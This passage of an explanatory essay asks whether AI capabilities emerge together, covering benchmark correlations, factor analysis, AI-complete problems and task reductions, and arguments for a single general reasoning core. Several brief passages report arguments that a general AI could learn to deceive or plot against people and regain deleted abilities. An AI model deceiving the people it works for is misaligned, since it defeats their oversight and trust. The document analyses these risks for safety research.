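# Do AI capabilities emerge together? Task reducibility, benchmark correlations and the case for narrow AI

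## What are narrow and general AI, and how are their abilities compared?

Narrow AI is strong in a limited domain and weak outside it, while general AI is strong across most of the intellectual work that people do. Chess programs are narrow, and today's large language models are much closer to general AI. The distinction matters for AI safety because some people want very strong AI in chosen fields, such as medicine, without a system that can also do everything else. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), proposes something like this. A common objection is that hard intellectual tasks are so closely related that a system able to do one is close to being able to do many others. Whether the objection holds depends on how AI capabilities relate to one another. A capability here means something a system can reliably do when its users prompt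 it properly and give it the right tools.

### A Go program and a language model

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, plays only the board game Go, which it plays better than any human. It can't translate a letter because it has no way to take text as input. A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude accepts any text, and the same model can translate the letter, draft a reply, fix a computer program and explain a point of tax law.

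Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compare AI systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with skilled adults, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. AlphaGo is at the top of the performance scale, but *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) notes that it is competent only at Go.

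Morris and colleagues sort systems into two columns, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) consider this too coarse. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, they treat generality as a matter of degree and propose levels from G.0 (no ability in any domain) to G.5 (every human cognitive task). They put AlphaGo at G.1 because it has a single speciality, and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2 because driving involves several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get G.3 because they work across domains that require different cognitive abilities. Those two models are now several generations old, and the best models of late 2026 would probably rate higher.

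*Keep the Future Human* adds the condition that a narrow system, besides being trained for one task or family of tasks, cannot transfer what it has learned. A system trained only on chemistry that turned out to be good at breaking into computers would therefore not count as narrow, however specialised its training.

Chess shows that a narrow system can do a hard task that people expected to require general intelligence. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recounts that many researchers in the 1970s thought chess required the whole of rational thought, since human players use planning, memory, perception and several kinds of learning. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge that went into it was useful for anything beyond similar board games. Similarly, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025),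 from Google DeepMind, rates the specialised system AlphaFold as better than the best scientists at predicting protein structures. However, the same paper describes a clear trend towards generalist systems, and how many other hard tasks narrow systems can do is an open question.

### How a language model gets its abilities

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. Developers don't pick out tasks at this stage, but this single objective produces many abilities at once, because predicting the next word of a French recipe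 takes different knowledge from predicting the next line of a proof.

Later training is more selective. Developers train the network on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own answers by people or other models, and on problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. On these problems, training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. A developer who wants a model with uneven abilities can therefore choose both the pretraining text and the tasks used in later training.

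### Breadth and generality

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, accepts that pretraining on this scale has been a triumph if the aim is to cover many tasks, and still calls the result "broader narrow intelligence". The phrase points at an ambiguity in "general". Breadth is the number of different things a system can do. Generality, in the stricter sense, is how far its abilities extend to tasks that neither the system nor its makers have met before. (Morris and colleagues use "generality" for breadth, although their "general" column also requires the ability to learn new skills.)

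Chollet uses an extreme example to show that having many skills is different from being able to learn new ones easily. He describes a program that stores game situations with the right move for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited data, this program can master any video game. But learning a thousand games this way makes it no better at learning the next one. We can also imagine the opposite kind of system, which can do little today but learns a new task from a handful of examples.

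*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether they concern what an AI can already do or what it can learn to do, and favours the second kind. It also denies that people have general intelligence, arguing that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by contrast, measures AI against a well-educated adult and gives equal weight in its score to ten broad abilities, such as general knowledge.

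Judging how general a system is requires accounting for the difficulty of the tasks it solves. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, compare two imaginary agents with the same average score, 0.625, over six tasks. The first gets a middling score on every task, while the second does well on some and fails two completely. The second is more general, despite its uneven scores, because it solves the easy questions in every subject and fails only the hard ones. The first misses both easy and hard questions and gets everything in one subject wrong. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore measure generality by how consistently an agent solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is, so a weak system can still be general.

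A plan to keep AI narrow can control breadth more easily than generality, because a broad system without generality is limited to the tasks its makers gave it. It is often hard to tell whether a language model is general or merely broad, because its pretraining text covers so much that few tasks are certainly new to it.

### Comparing many models at once

Most evidence on how AI abilities correlate comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might consist of several hundred programming problems, scored by the percentage that a model solves. Researchers run many models on many benchmarks and put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The table covers only the abilities that have been tested, and according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing benchmarks do not cover the full breadth of human cognition.

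Such a table can show whether models that do well in one column also do well in the others. Here are invented scores for four models.

| Model | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 15 |
| D | 40 | 90 |

The correlation coefficient measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). For this table it is 0.83, below 1 because model D's law score is far above the line through the others. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models. The models rank in the same order, A, B, C, D, in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. Researchers often prefer rank correlation for benchmarks, because a step from 90% to 95% may be a much bigger achievement than a step from 40% to 45%.

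With thirty benchmarks there are 435 pairs of columns, and one wants a summary. The standard methods come from the study of human intelligence. Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all the correlations are positive, a positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every test:

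score on a test = loading × *g* + a remainder peculiar to that test

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. Factor analysis estimates loadings from a table of scores, and it allows for several factors if one does not fit. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about general intelligence in AI has largely not referred to this older work.

Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis but requires no assumptions about hidden factors. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance, which is the spread of scores among the models. The second captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on.

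Suppose that five tests all correlate with one another at 0.7. Rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 5. The tests are interchangeable, so the first component weights them equally. By convention the squares of the weights add up to 1 (otherwise one could inflate the variance at will by using bigger weights), so each weight is 1/√5. The variance of the weighted sum is then one fifth of the sum of all the entries in the five-by-five table of correlations. That table holds five 1s, for each test with itself, and twenty 0.7s, which makes 19, and a fifth of 19 is 3.8. The first component's share of the total is 3.8 / 5 = 76%. In general, for *k* tests that all correlate at *r*,

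share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

and here (1 + 4 × 0.7) / 5 = 0.76. Factor analysis of the same five tests gives 70%, because it sets aside the part of each score that is peculiar to one test, and the component soaks up some of that.

Percentages like these are less impressive than they seem, because five uncorrelated tests still give a first component with 20% of the variance, and a modest correlation of 0.3 between every pair gives 44%. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi (2007) generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests with no common cause, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. Shalizi points out that, as a matter of algebra, a general factor must appear whenever all the correlations are positive. Shalizi's analysis of ten attributes of cars also yields a leading factor, which mostly separates big cars from small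 ones.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that the general factor, *g*, describes a population of test-takers and does not measure how general any one of them is. Similarly, for AI, a large first component describes the set of models in the table, and a different set might give a different component.

### What it means for capabilities to come together

People who say that AI capabilities come together may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

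People who say AI abilities emerge together may mean that scores correlate across models. This is a claim about existing systems, and it can be true for reasons unrelated to how abilities depend on each other. A company with more computing power and data can make its model better at coding, law and translation at the same time. Similarly, rich households tend to have both better cars and better kitchens, though neither depends on the other.

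Or they may mean co-emergence, in which different abilities appear at about the same point as developers build larger models. Correlation does not guarantee this. For example, arithmetic might appear in models with 10 billion adjustable numbers and legal reasoning only at 100 billion. If a researcher tested six models, two of them too small for either ability, one in between and three large enough for both, and scored each ability as present or absent, the two abilities would correlate at 0.71. Yet a developer who stopped at the in-between size would have a model that can do arithmetic but not legal reasoning.

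The remaining claim is that changing one ability in a model causes another to change. For example, training on mathematics might improve coding, or removing knowledge of viruses might damage the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. When the change comes from training, researchers call it transfer. Transfer can be negative, meaning that training on one thing makes a model worse at another. It can also be stronger in one direction than the other, as in Chollet's point that general abilities are enough to learn chess but learning chess does not produce general abilities.

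A plan to keep AI narrow depends mostly on whether giving a model one ability causes it to gain another. Suppose a developer wants a model that is excellent at biology but cannot hack. Nearly all existing models come from companies that wanted them to be good at everything, so this developer will change how the model is made, by leaving out some data, adding other data or trying to delete an ability afterwards. If the resulting model excels at biology and cannot hack, the plan has cleared its main technical hurdle, even if the two abilities correlate at 0.9 across public models. If learning enough biology also teaches the model to hack, a low correlation doesn't help the developer. Co-emergence matters mainly to a developer who hopes to stop scaling at a size where the model has the wanted ability but not the unwanted one.

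Testing the causal claim requires experiments that change one ability and measure the rest, because a table of scores cannot settle it. Even before such experiments, there is an argument for expecting a connection between abilities. It starts from reductions, which are ways of solving one task by using a solver for another.

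## What does it mean for one task to reduce to another?

In computer science, a task A reduces to a task B if any solver for B can be used to solve A with little extra computation. The solver for B serves as a subroutine that you can query without knowing how it works. Computer scientists call such a subroutine an oracle.

For example, multiplication reduces to squaring. Imagine a calculator that can add, subtract, halve and square but has no multiplication key. To multiply 7 by 5 on it, square their sum, which gives 144. Subtract the square of 7 and the square of 5, which leaves 70, and halve that to get 35. The method works for any two numbers because

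*x* × *y* = ((*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*²) / 2

and it costs three squarings and a few cheap steps. Squaring also reduces to multiplication, since a square is a number times itself, so neither task is much harder than the other.

Other reductions seem to go only one way. Testing whether a number is prime reduces to factoring, because a number's factors show whether it is prime. But fast tests for primes have long existed, and they have not made large numbers easy to factor. In general, if A reduces to B, B is at least as hard as A, apart from the work of doing the reduction.

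The direction of a reduction is easy to get wrong in arguments about AI. Every intellectual task reduces to general intelligence, because a system that can do every task can do that one. To show that a system that can do one task is close to doing all the others, we need reductions in the opposite direction, from the other tasks to that one.

The limit on how much computation a reduction may use matters just as much. Without it, we could "reduce" a hard timetabling problem to checking whether a number is zero. The reduction would try every possible timetable, write down 0 if one of them works and 1 if none does, and pass that number to the zero-checker. It would have solved the timetabling problem before the zero-checker ran. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, therefore usually requires a reduction to run in polynomial time, which means that its running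 time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as the square or the cube.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The best-known class is NP, which contains yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". For example, deciding whether a school can have a timetable without clashes is in NP, because a proposed timetable is easy to check. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems are complete for NP, or "NP-complete". They all reduce to one another, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for everything in NP.

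### From NP-complete to AI-complete

"Task reducibility theory" refers to a family of arguments that hard cognitive tasks reduce to one another, so that nobody can build a system that has one of these abilities without the others. The theory has no canonical statement. Its parts come from complexity theory, researchers' slang, a few formal papers and some blog posts, which differ on what a task is and how many resources a reduction may use.

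The researcher Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with NP-complete. In 1991 the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, applied it to problems whose solution presupposes human-level AI, such as seeing or understanding language as well as a person does. The evidence was that every attempt to solve one of these problems separately had failed. They looked modular, but each seemed to need too much context and intelligence.

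A problem could be called AI-complete because nobody will solve it before human-level AI exists, or because a solution to it would give us human-level AI. Only the second meaning involves a reduction, because two problems can both be very hard without a solution to one helping with the other. LessWrong, a forum with its own reference pages on AI, defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution is equivalent to creating general AI, but adds that people mostly use the term to say that a problem is difficult.

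Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, tried to make the idea precise. Standard complexity theory needs an exact definition of each problem, and tasks such as judging whether a picture of a chair makes sense don't have one. Shahaf and Amir therefore proposed a human-assisted Turing machine, an ordinary computer that can pass questions to a human, who acts as the oracle. The difficulty of a task then has two parts, the computer's work and the human's. Finding the dogs in a thousand holiday photos, for example, might take a thousand glances from the human and a little bookkeeping from the computer. In the simplest version, the human answers instantly and correctly. Other versions allow for a human who takes time, makes mistakes or does better when paid.

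According to the University of Illinois' *Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans*, Amir was motivated by dissatisfaction with research that split such problems into pieces and solved the pieces in isolation. The model relates some problems to each other. For example, understanding written language reduces to understanding speech, because software can read a text aloud with little computation. Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014), in *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation*, used a similar model to compare systems that send part of their work to people.

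For narrow AI, however, the model has a serious limitation. In this model, a reduction shows that one task takes no more human effort than another, but the human supplying that effort can already do everything else people do. It doesn't follow that a machine that replaced the human on one task could do the others.

### Is the Turing test AI-complete?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the most explicit definitions in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012). They start from an imaginary oracle that can do anything any human mind can do. It takes a string of text or data as input and returns another string.

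- An AI problem is any problem that this human oracle can solve.
- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every AI problem into it.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. It need not be solvable by humans.
- A problem is AI-easy if a computer can solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

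Yampolskiy then argues that the Turing test is AI-complete. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a person. Humans can pass, so the test is an AI problem. Any AI problem has an input and a correct output, so the judge can type the input as a question and expect the output as the reply. Copying out a question takes very little time, so every AI problem reduces to the Turing test.

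More reductions follow from this one. The Turing test reduces to answering questions, if a question can refer to earlier ones, and answering written questions reduces to understanding speech. Programming is AI-hard, because one can ask a perfect programmer for a program that replies to the judge as an average human would. Yampolskiy doesn't call it AI-complete, since some programming assignments are beyond any human. He also lists machine translation, foreign policy and dreaming as likely candidates, without proof.

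One problem with the argument is that a machine can pass for a human without matching the best human at everything. If the judge asks for a proof of a difficult theorem, most people would say they can't give one, and a machine could pass by saying the same. In the sample conversation in Turing's 1950 paper, the hidden player declines to write a sonnet, saying it has no talent for poetry. Yampolskiy also describes an oracle that gives the average human answer. Using that oracle would remove the mismatch, but it would also shrink the class of AI problems to those that average people can solve.

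If we instead require the machine to answer every question as well as the best human would, the reduction works, but only because we have assumed a machine that can do everything. Karp's reductions are interesting because they connect problems that look unrelated. For example, a question about timetables can encode questions about maps and circuits. The Turing test includes all other questions only because the judge may ask anything. Similarly, the argument about programming assumes a perfect programmer. Someone with ordinary professional skill couldn't carry out that assignment, so the reduction implies little about a system that programs as well as a professional.

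A useful definition for AI also has to count actual resources, such as hours, money and the size of the computer, instead of relying on polynomial time. Polynomial time describes how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit, but a person can read only so much in a lifetime. So a human could answer only finitely many questions, and a gigantic table could hold all the answers. Complexity theory counts looking things up in a table of fixed size as fast, however large the table. Taken literally, then, every AI problem is already easy without an oracle, and nearly every one is AI-complete. Even chess would be AI-complete, although Yampolskiy sensibly rules it out because a chessboard can hold too little information to encode an arbitrary question.

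### Nardo's criterion

Cleo Nardo's *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* (2023) gives a definition that can count such overhead. The post responds to people who say that an AI system isn't really writing poetry or planning, and is just predicting words or multiplying matrices. Nardo argues that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which one a machine is "really doing". Nardo calls this the X-Y criterion and defines "reduce" in two ways.

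In computational reduction, a task is a way of processing information. Task X reduces to task Y if, for every algorithm that solves Y, there is a helper algorithm that solves X by interacting with it. The two together must not use much more time, memory or other computing resources on X than the original algorithm uses on Y.

Physical reduction has the same form, but a task is now a change in the state of the world. Machines take the place of algorithms, and the costs are things like energy, hardware and money. Nardo prefers this version because physical resources are what people care about saving, and because many tasks aren't calculations. By this standard a bucket of pebbles is a sheep counter if a shepherd can use it to count sheep, and ChatGPT is a poetry writer if someone can use it to write poetry. (Nardo also believes that the two definitions become identical when restated for quantum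 information, but leaves out the details.)

The main argument for the criterion comes from how we already talk about computers. A phone running Google Maps only lights up pixels. When we say it finds the shortest route to the pub, we mean we can use it to find the route with very little effort. At the lowest level a computer just changes voltages, and to describe this as multiplying matrices we must decide what the voltages stand for. Nardo concludes that if we accept that a computer multiplies matrices, we have no deep reason to deny that it recognises dogs.

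Nardo also claims that the word "computation" would mean nothing without the criterion. That is too strong, since philosophers have proposed very different accounts of what makes a physical system compute, as Shagrir points out in *The Nature of Physical Computation*.

Nardo doesn't think the criterion matters for the risks of AI, because a deceptive chatbot is just as dangerous when described as a word predictor. But the definition of reduction does matter for narrow AI. If hard tasks reduce to one another in Nardo's sense, anyone with a machine for one of them has a machine for the others with little extra work, whatever its makers intended.

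Comments under Nardo's post pointed out a gap in the definition. A reader suggested that copying a poem reduces to writing one, because you could have the poet Rilke write it and then copy the result. Yet a teacher who set a poem as homework would see a big difference between the two. Nardo answered that neither task reduces to the other, because copying means turning any given page of poetry into two, which Rilke might be unable to do, and a photocopier can't turn a blank page into a poem. The reader replied that someone could copy the given page while Rilke wrote something else. Together they would get the copying done with little more effort than Rilke's own work takes.

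The wording does allow this, because it doesn't require the helper to make any use of the solver. For example, weather forecasting would reduce to chess if a weather program took about as much compute as a chess program, because the helper could simply run the weather program alongside the chess program. The definition should therefore require the helper to use much less compute than any machine that could do the task alone. Complexity theorists handle the same issue by allowing only reductions that are much weaker than the problems they compare.

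### Partial reductions and the case of chess

Other readers objected that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly. When the match is only partial, a description that works in ordinary cases can fail in unusual ones, which may be the cases with the highest stakes. Nardo accepted that every such description fails under some conditions. We say that a desktop computer multiplies matrices, meaning under normal conditions, even though it wouldn't do so in the sun's corona.

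But the disputed cases usually lie between normal conditions and the sun's corona. One reader cited a video game engine that uses shortcuts to draw convincing light in most scenes but goes wrong when a scene is full of mirrors and glass. Another mentioned an image classifier that labels a piece of paper as a dog because "dog" is written on it. Nardo answered that "this machine does X" becomes more true as the machine does X more reliably, in more environments and with more resistance to trick inputs. I think that is reasonable, but it makes reduction a matter of degree, so the all-or-nothing criterion is no longer much help in deciding these cases.

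Chess turned out not to need general intelligence, and one reader thought it reasonable to say that a chess program isn't really thinking strategically and is just running a chess algorithm. Another reader replied that nobody says chess engines think strategically. To conflict with Nardo's criterion, someone would have to say that the engines aren't playing chess and are just searching a tree of moves, which would be silly.

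The retort defends the criterion, but chess still counts against the broader argument that a system able to do one hard task will be able to do the others. Playing chess reduces to general strategic thinking, since a good general thinker can learn the game. General strategic thinking does not reduce to playing chess, although people assumed it did. Later work qualifies the example slightly. The *‘AI chess’ directory* on Gwern Branwen's website lists a 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues in which a single learning algorithm mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The algorithm is fairly general, but it trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go.

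Some readers also objected that when humans write a poem, it involves thoughts and feelings as well as words. Nardo replied that two processes can do the same thing without being identical, as when a calculator and a person both add. This is enough if we only want to know what someone could achieve with a machine. The inner workings matter more when we have to predict how it will behave in untested situations. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, makes a similar point about reasoning: whether a model reasons or only produces text that looks like reasoning affects how far we can trust it.

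### Reductions between robot tasks

Ho, Farid and Majumdar (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Comparing the Complexity of Robotic Tasks*, offer a stricter definition. They describe a robot's behaviour by a policy, a rule that turns what the robot observes into an action. Task A reduces to task B if, for every policy that succeeds at B, there are an encoder and a decoder that turn it into a policy that succeeds at A:

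action in A = decoder(policy for B(encoder(observation in A)))

For example, suppose a robot has to cross a square map with obstacles to reach a goal on the eastern edge, and we have a policy that always reaches a goal on the northern edge. The encoder rotates the map a quarter-turn anticlockwise, which puts the goal on the northern edge. The policy takes the rotated map and outputs a move, perhaps north. The decoder rotates the move back, and the robot goes east. The northern task reduces to the eastern one in the same way, with the rotations reversed, so the two tasks are equivalent.

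This definition allows the helper to consult the solver only once for each action, while Nardo's sets no such limit. Under a one-call rule, multiplication wouldn't reduce to squaring if the helper could otherwise only add, subtract and halve, because it would need more than one square. Ho and colleagues also require the user to state which encoders and decoders are permitted, such as neural networks below a certain size. A tight enough limit fixes the problem in Nardo's definition, since a small encoder can't do the whole task itself.

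For tasks without an exact reduction, Ho and colleagues define a score from 0 to 1 for how complex one task is relative to another, and give an algorithm for estimating it. This handles partial reductions better than adding disclaimers does. But the reductions they work through are for navigation and grasping, which are far simpler than law or biology. They also compare finished policies without considering the effort of finding them, so we can't infer from a reduction in their sense how training on one task affects another, or how benchmark scores on the two will be related.

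### The missing reductions

Hardly anyone has written out a reduction between tasks that matter for general AI, such as one that turns a system with perfect language understanding into a system that proves theorems. Michael Nielsen, in *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, tried to work out what perfect solvers would give us and was disappointed by how little he could find. Even a perfect image classifier wouldn't necessarily pick out the separate objects in a picture. A program that does this for still pictures may fail on video, with objects appearing and disappearing from one frame to the next.

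Nielsen also imagines a system that translates difficult mathematics books perfectly. It may understand the mathematics in some sense, but it only accepts text in one language and returns it in another. If you give it an unproved conjecture in French, it returns the same conjecture in English, without a proof. Nielsen concludes that "interface matters", and he doubts that any narrowly defined problem is AI-complete.

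A translation sometimes reveals the answer to another question. For example, in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the French pronoun for "it" must be masculine if it refers to the trophy and feminine if it refers to the suitcase, so a correct translation shows which of them is too big. Many common-sense questions could be put in this form, which gives a clumsy but real reduction from answering them to translating. But this only works for questions that a good translator has to settle. If the right pronoun depended on whether an unproved conjecture was true, even the best human translator wouldn't know which one to use.

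A system that understands language perfectly and can also converse has a much wider interface. We could explain the rules of logic to it and ask whether each line of a proposed proof follows from the earlier ones. But we would still have to find a proof to check. With ten plausible options for each of fifty lines, there are 10⁵⁰ candidates, so the reduction requires far too much computation. If understanding mathematics includes knowing which step to try next, the search could be short, but then we have assumed most of the ability we wanted to derive. Today's language models can both discuss mathematics and prove theorems, but their developers trained them on both, so we can't tell from their success whether training on either one alone would have produced both abilities.

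## What do reduction arguments predict about capabilities?

If task A reduces to task B, skill at B sets a minimum level for skill at A. A model that is good at B can convert each A problem into B problems, solve those, and convert the answers back. It can still score much higher on A than on B, because it may have better ways of doing A that don't involve B.

### How high is the floor?

Suppose task A is to find the cheapest of three phone contracts, and task B is to work out what one contract costs per year. A reduces to B with three queries and an easy comparison. If a model gets 90% of B questions right and its errors are independent, it gets all three costs right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, so it should score at least 73% on A. It may well score more, since a small mistake in one cost often leaves the same contract cheapest. At 50% on B the floor is only 12.5%. For a reduction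 that needs *k* correct answers,

floor under A = (score on B)^*k*

Long reductions therefore guarantee little unless the model is nearly perfect at B. With fifty queries, 99% accuracy on B gives a floor of 61%, and 90% accuracy gives a floor of 0.5%. A model does better if it can recognise its mistakes and try again. With a reliable check and two independent attempts at each query, 50% accuracy on B rises to 75%, which raises the floor for three queries from 12.5% to 42%.

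Real errors may not be independent. If the model misunderstands one company's charges and all three contracts come from that company, the errors fall in the same A problem. Fewer A problems then fail, which can raise the floor towards 90%. In the worst case, every error falls in a different A problem. The floor is then 100 − 3 × 10 = 70% for a model that scores 90% on B, and there is no floor above 0% for a model that scores 50%.

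### What the scores should look like

A model that scores 90% on B and 40% on A would count against the reduction, or at least against the model's ability to use it, but one that scores 10% on B and 95% on A would not. A scatter plot with B scores on the horizontal axis and A scores on the vertical axis would therefore have an empty bottom-right corner, and the correlation may be modest. If B scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and A scores are spread evenly between the floor for three queries and 100%, the correlation is about 0.48.

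Abilities A and B must emerge together only if each reduces to the other in a few queries. If each reduction takes three queries, a model that scores 90% on B must score between 73% and 97% on A. For a model that scores 50% on B, the range widens to between 12.5% and 79%. If each reduction takes one query, the two scores must be equal.

Similar reasoning applies to training and removing capabilities. If task A reduces to task B, training a model on B raises the minimum performance we should expect on A, but training on A may not help with B. Removing a model's ability to compare phone contracts achieves little if it can still work out what each one costs, because it can then compare the costs.

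These predictions are about finished models and do not account for the effort of learning. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) measures a task's difficulty by the computation needed to find an acceptable method for it. One task covers another if finding a method for both takes no more effort than finding a method for the first alone. For example, adding numbers in general covers adding zero to a number. However, only the best method for the covering task has to work on the covered task, so a pupil who has memorised a page of sums may do well on an addition test and still not know how to add zero.

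*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on writing programs for 12 pairs of problems. Each pair had an NP-complete problem and a similar one with a fast solution. In one pair, the program has to colour the points of a network so that linked points differ, using either three colours (NP-complete) or two (easy). Colouring with two reduces to colouring with three, because an extra point linked to all the others uses up one colour. The models averaged 75% with two colours and 40% with three. Across all 144 combinations of model and pair, the model did worse on the NP-complete version in 137.

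This is consistent with a one-way reduction but is weak evidence for one, because the models could have solved the easy problems directly, and any two tasks of unequal difficulty would give a similar pattern. One of the seven exceptions is more informative. Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small Google model, scored 74% on a problem of forming groups of three but only 33% on the version with pairs. A program that matches workers, jobs and machines can also match workers with jobs, if you give each worker a machine that nobody else can use. The model evidently didn't use this reduction, or its programs were too slow when it did.

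### Why a reduction may not show up in the scores

A reduction from task A to task B shows that anyone with a solver for B could do A by converting it to B. For ability at B to raise a model's score on A, the model has to find the conversion and carry it out, which can be harder than either task. *The Karp Dataset* (2025), a collection of 90 reductions for training and testing language models, describes finding one as "a high-level reasoning task".

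*Problem Reductions at Scale* (Pan, An and Liu, 2026) presents a software library of 265 reductions and tests it on a management problem. Claude Opus 4.7 had to divide 150 people into two teams to maximise the total score of pairs on opposite teams. In seven of ten runs on its own, it matched the best solution found by any set-up. With a tool for looking up reductions, it did so in all ten, although it generated about twice as much text. This was only ten runs of one problem, but the result shows how a model can lack a reduction and still have everything else it needs to solve a problem.

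This gap is only weak evidence that a model is safe. A missing conversion lowers the model's score much more than its capability, because a user can supply the conversion.

The converted problems may also differ from those on the B benchmark. In complexity theory a solver must be right on every input, but a benchmark score is an average over one set of questions. If a model gets 90% on the benchmark but only 60% on the converted problems, the floor for three queries drops from 73% to 22%.

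Language models are sensitive to how a problem is worded. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) found that they solve NP-hard problems better when the problems are worded as in a textbook than when they are disguised. Sayeedi and colleagues had another AI reword their problems without changing the answers, and average accuracy fell from 86% to 56% on the easy problems and from 61% to 42% on the NP-complete ones. These drops are probably larger than an ordinary conversion would cause, because the AI kept rewording each problem to make a panel of models fail.

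Reductions also add overhead, because they can produce a much larger problem than the original. One reduction in Pan and colleagues' library turns a list of logical conditions into a network with a point for every mention of a variable. A hundred conditions that mention three variables each give 300 points and up to about 45,000 links. Chaining reductions compounds the growth. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* makes the wider point that an ability can be general in principle but useless in practice. Its example is a method that sorts a list by inserting the items one at a time, which works on any list but takes on the order of a trillion steps for a million items, compared with about 20 million for a good method.

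Language models don't always fail on bigger problems, though. *LLM Complexity* (2026) reports that on search problems, models can often concentrate on a few plausible candidates, so their accuracy depends only weakly on problem size.

### One core of general reasoning

Capabilities might come together even if nobody ever finds the reductions. Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that general intelligence is a single mechanism, which a system either has or lacks. Ruthenis compares the ability to reason about unfamiliar things to Turing-completeness, the low standard that a set of instructions must meet to be able to carry out any computation. On this view, people use the same ability to understand particles, markets and the plots of novels, which follow very different rules, and any agent in a world too large to model in full would need it.

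On this view, general intelligence has no separate domains. Inventing a new branch of mathematics means grasping unfamiliar objects and working out what to do with them, and a system that can do this can also work out how to deceive people. Ruthenis writes that an AI that can engineer nanotechnology but can't plot is no more possible than one "capable of driving red cars but not blue ones". Deleting an ability might work in a simpler system that keeps it in a separate module, but a general system would develop it again.

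Driving a blue car reduces to driving a red one with no extra work because colour doesn't affect the steering. Nobody has described a similar reduction from deceiving people to designing molecules, so the comparison with cars illustrates Ruthenis's conclusion but doesn't support it.

A reader objected that logic, planning, strategy games and language each once seemed to need a general core, but each turned out to be something that could be broken down into parts, like any other technology. The reader also pointed out that Turing-completeness is very easy to achieve. If general reasoning is too, AI systems may have crossed the threshold decades ago, and there may be no sudden jump to come. Ruthenis replied that if true generality didn't exist, we would expect some animals to behave in ways people could never understand, but we can always work out what an animal is doing and why.

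The theory is hard to test on current models because uneven abilities would fit it whether a model had a weak core or none. Ruthenis allows that a new core might start out weak, so that visible skills lag behind it. Before language models began proving important theorems, Ruthenis also believed that the models of 2023 had no core and only recombined a vast stock of learned patterns.

Whether skill transfers between fields is a clearer test. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts a single universal method with an ensemble of narrow ones. Getting better at prediction in one field should help in others if there is a universal method, but it need not if there is an ensemble. Human brains provide some evidence for the ensemble. Brain damage can destroy the ability to recognise faces while leaving the ability to recognise objects, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. But in people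 born blind, the visual part of the brain is used for other tasks, such as reading Braille, which suggests a more general ability to learn.

### Shared representations

Neural networks encode each input as a list of numbers, called a representation, and many abilities may draw on the same one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that different networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, because they all approach a statistical model of the same reality. Far fewer representations are likely to be good enough for a hundred tasks than for one. If this is right, training a network on many tasks pushes it towards a representation that is useful for other tasks too, and improving that representation should improve many abilities together.

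To test this, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together, for example whether the nearest neighbours of a beach photo matched those of its caption. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

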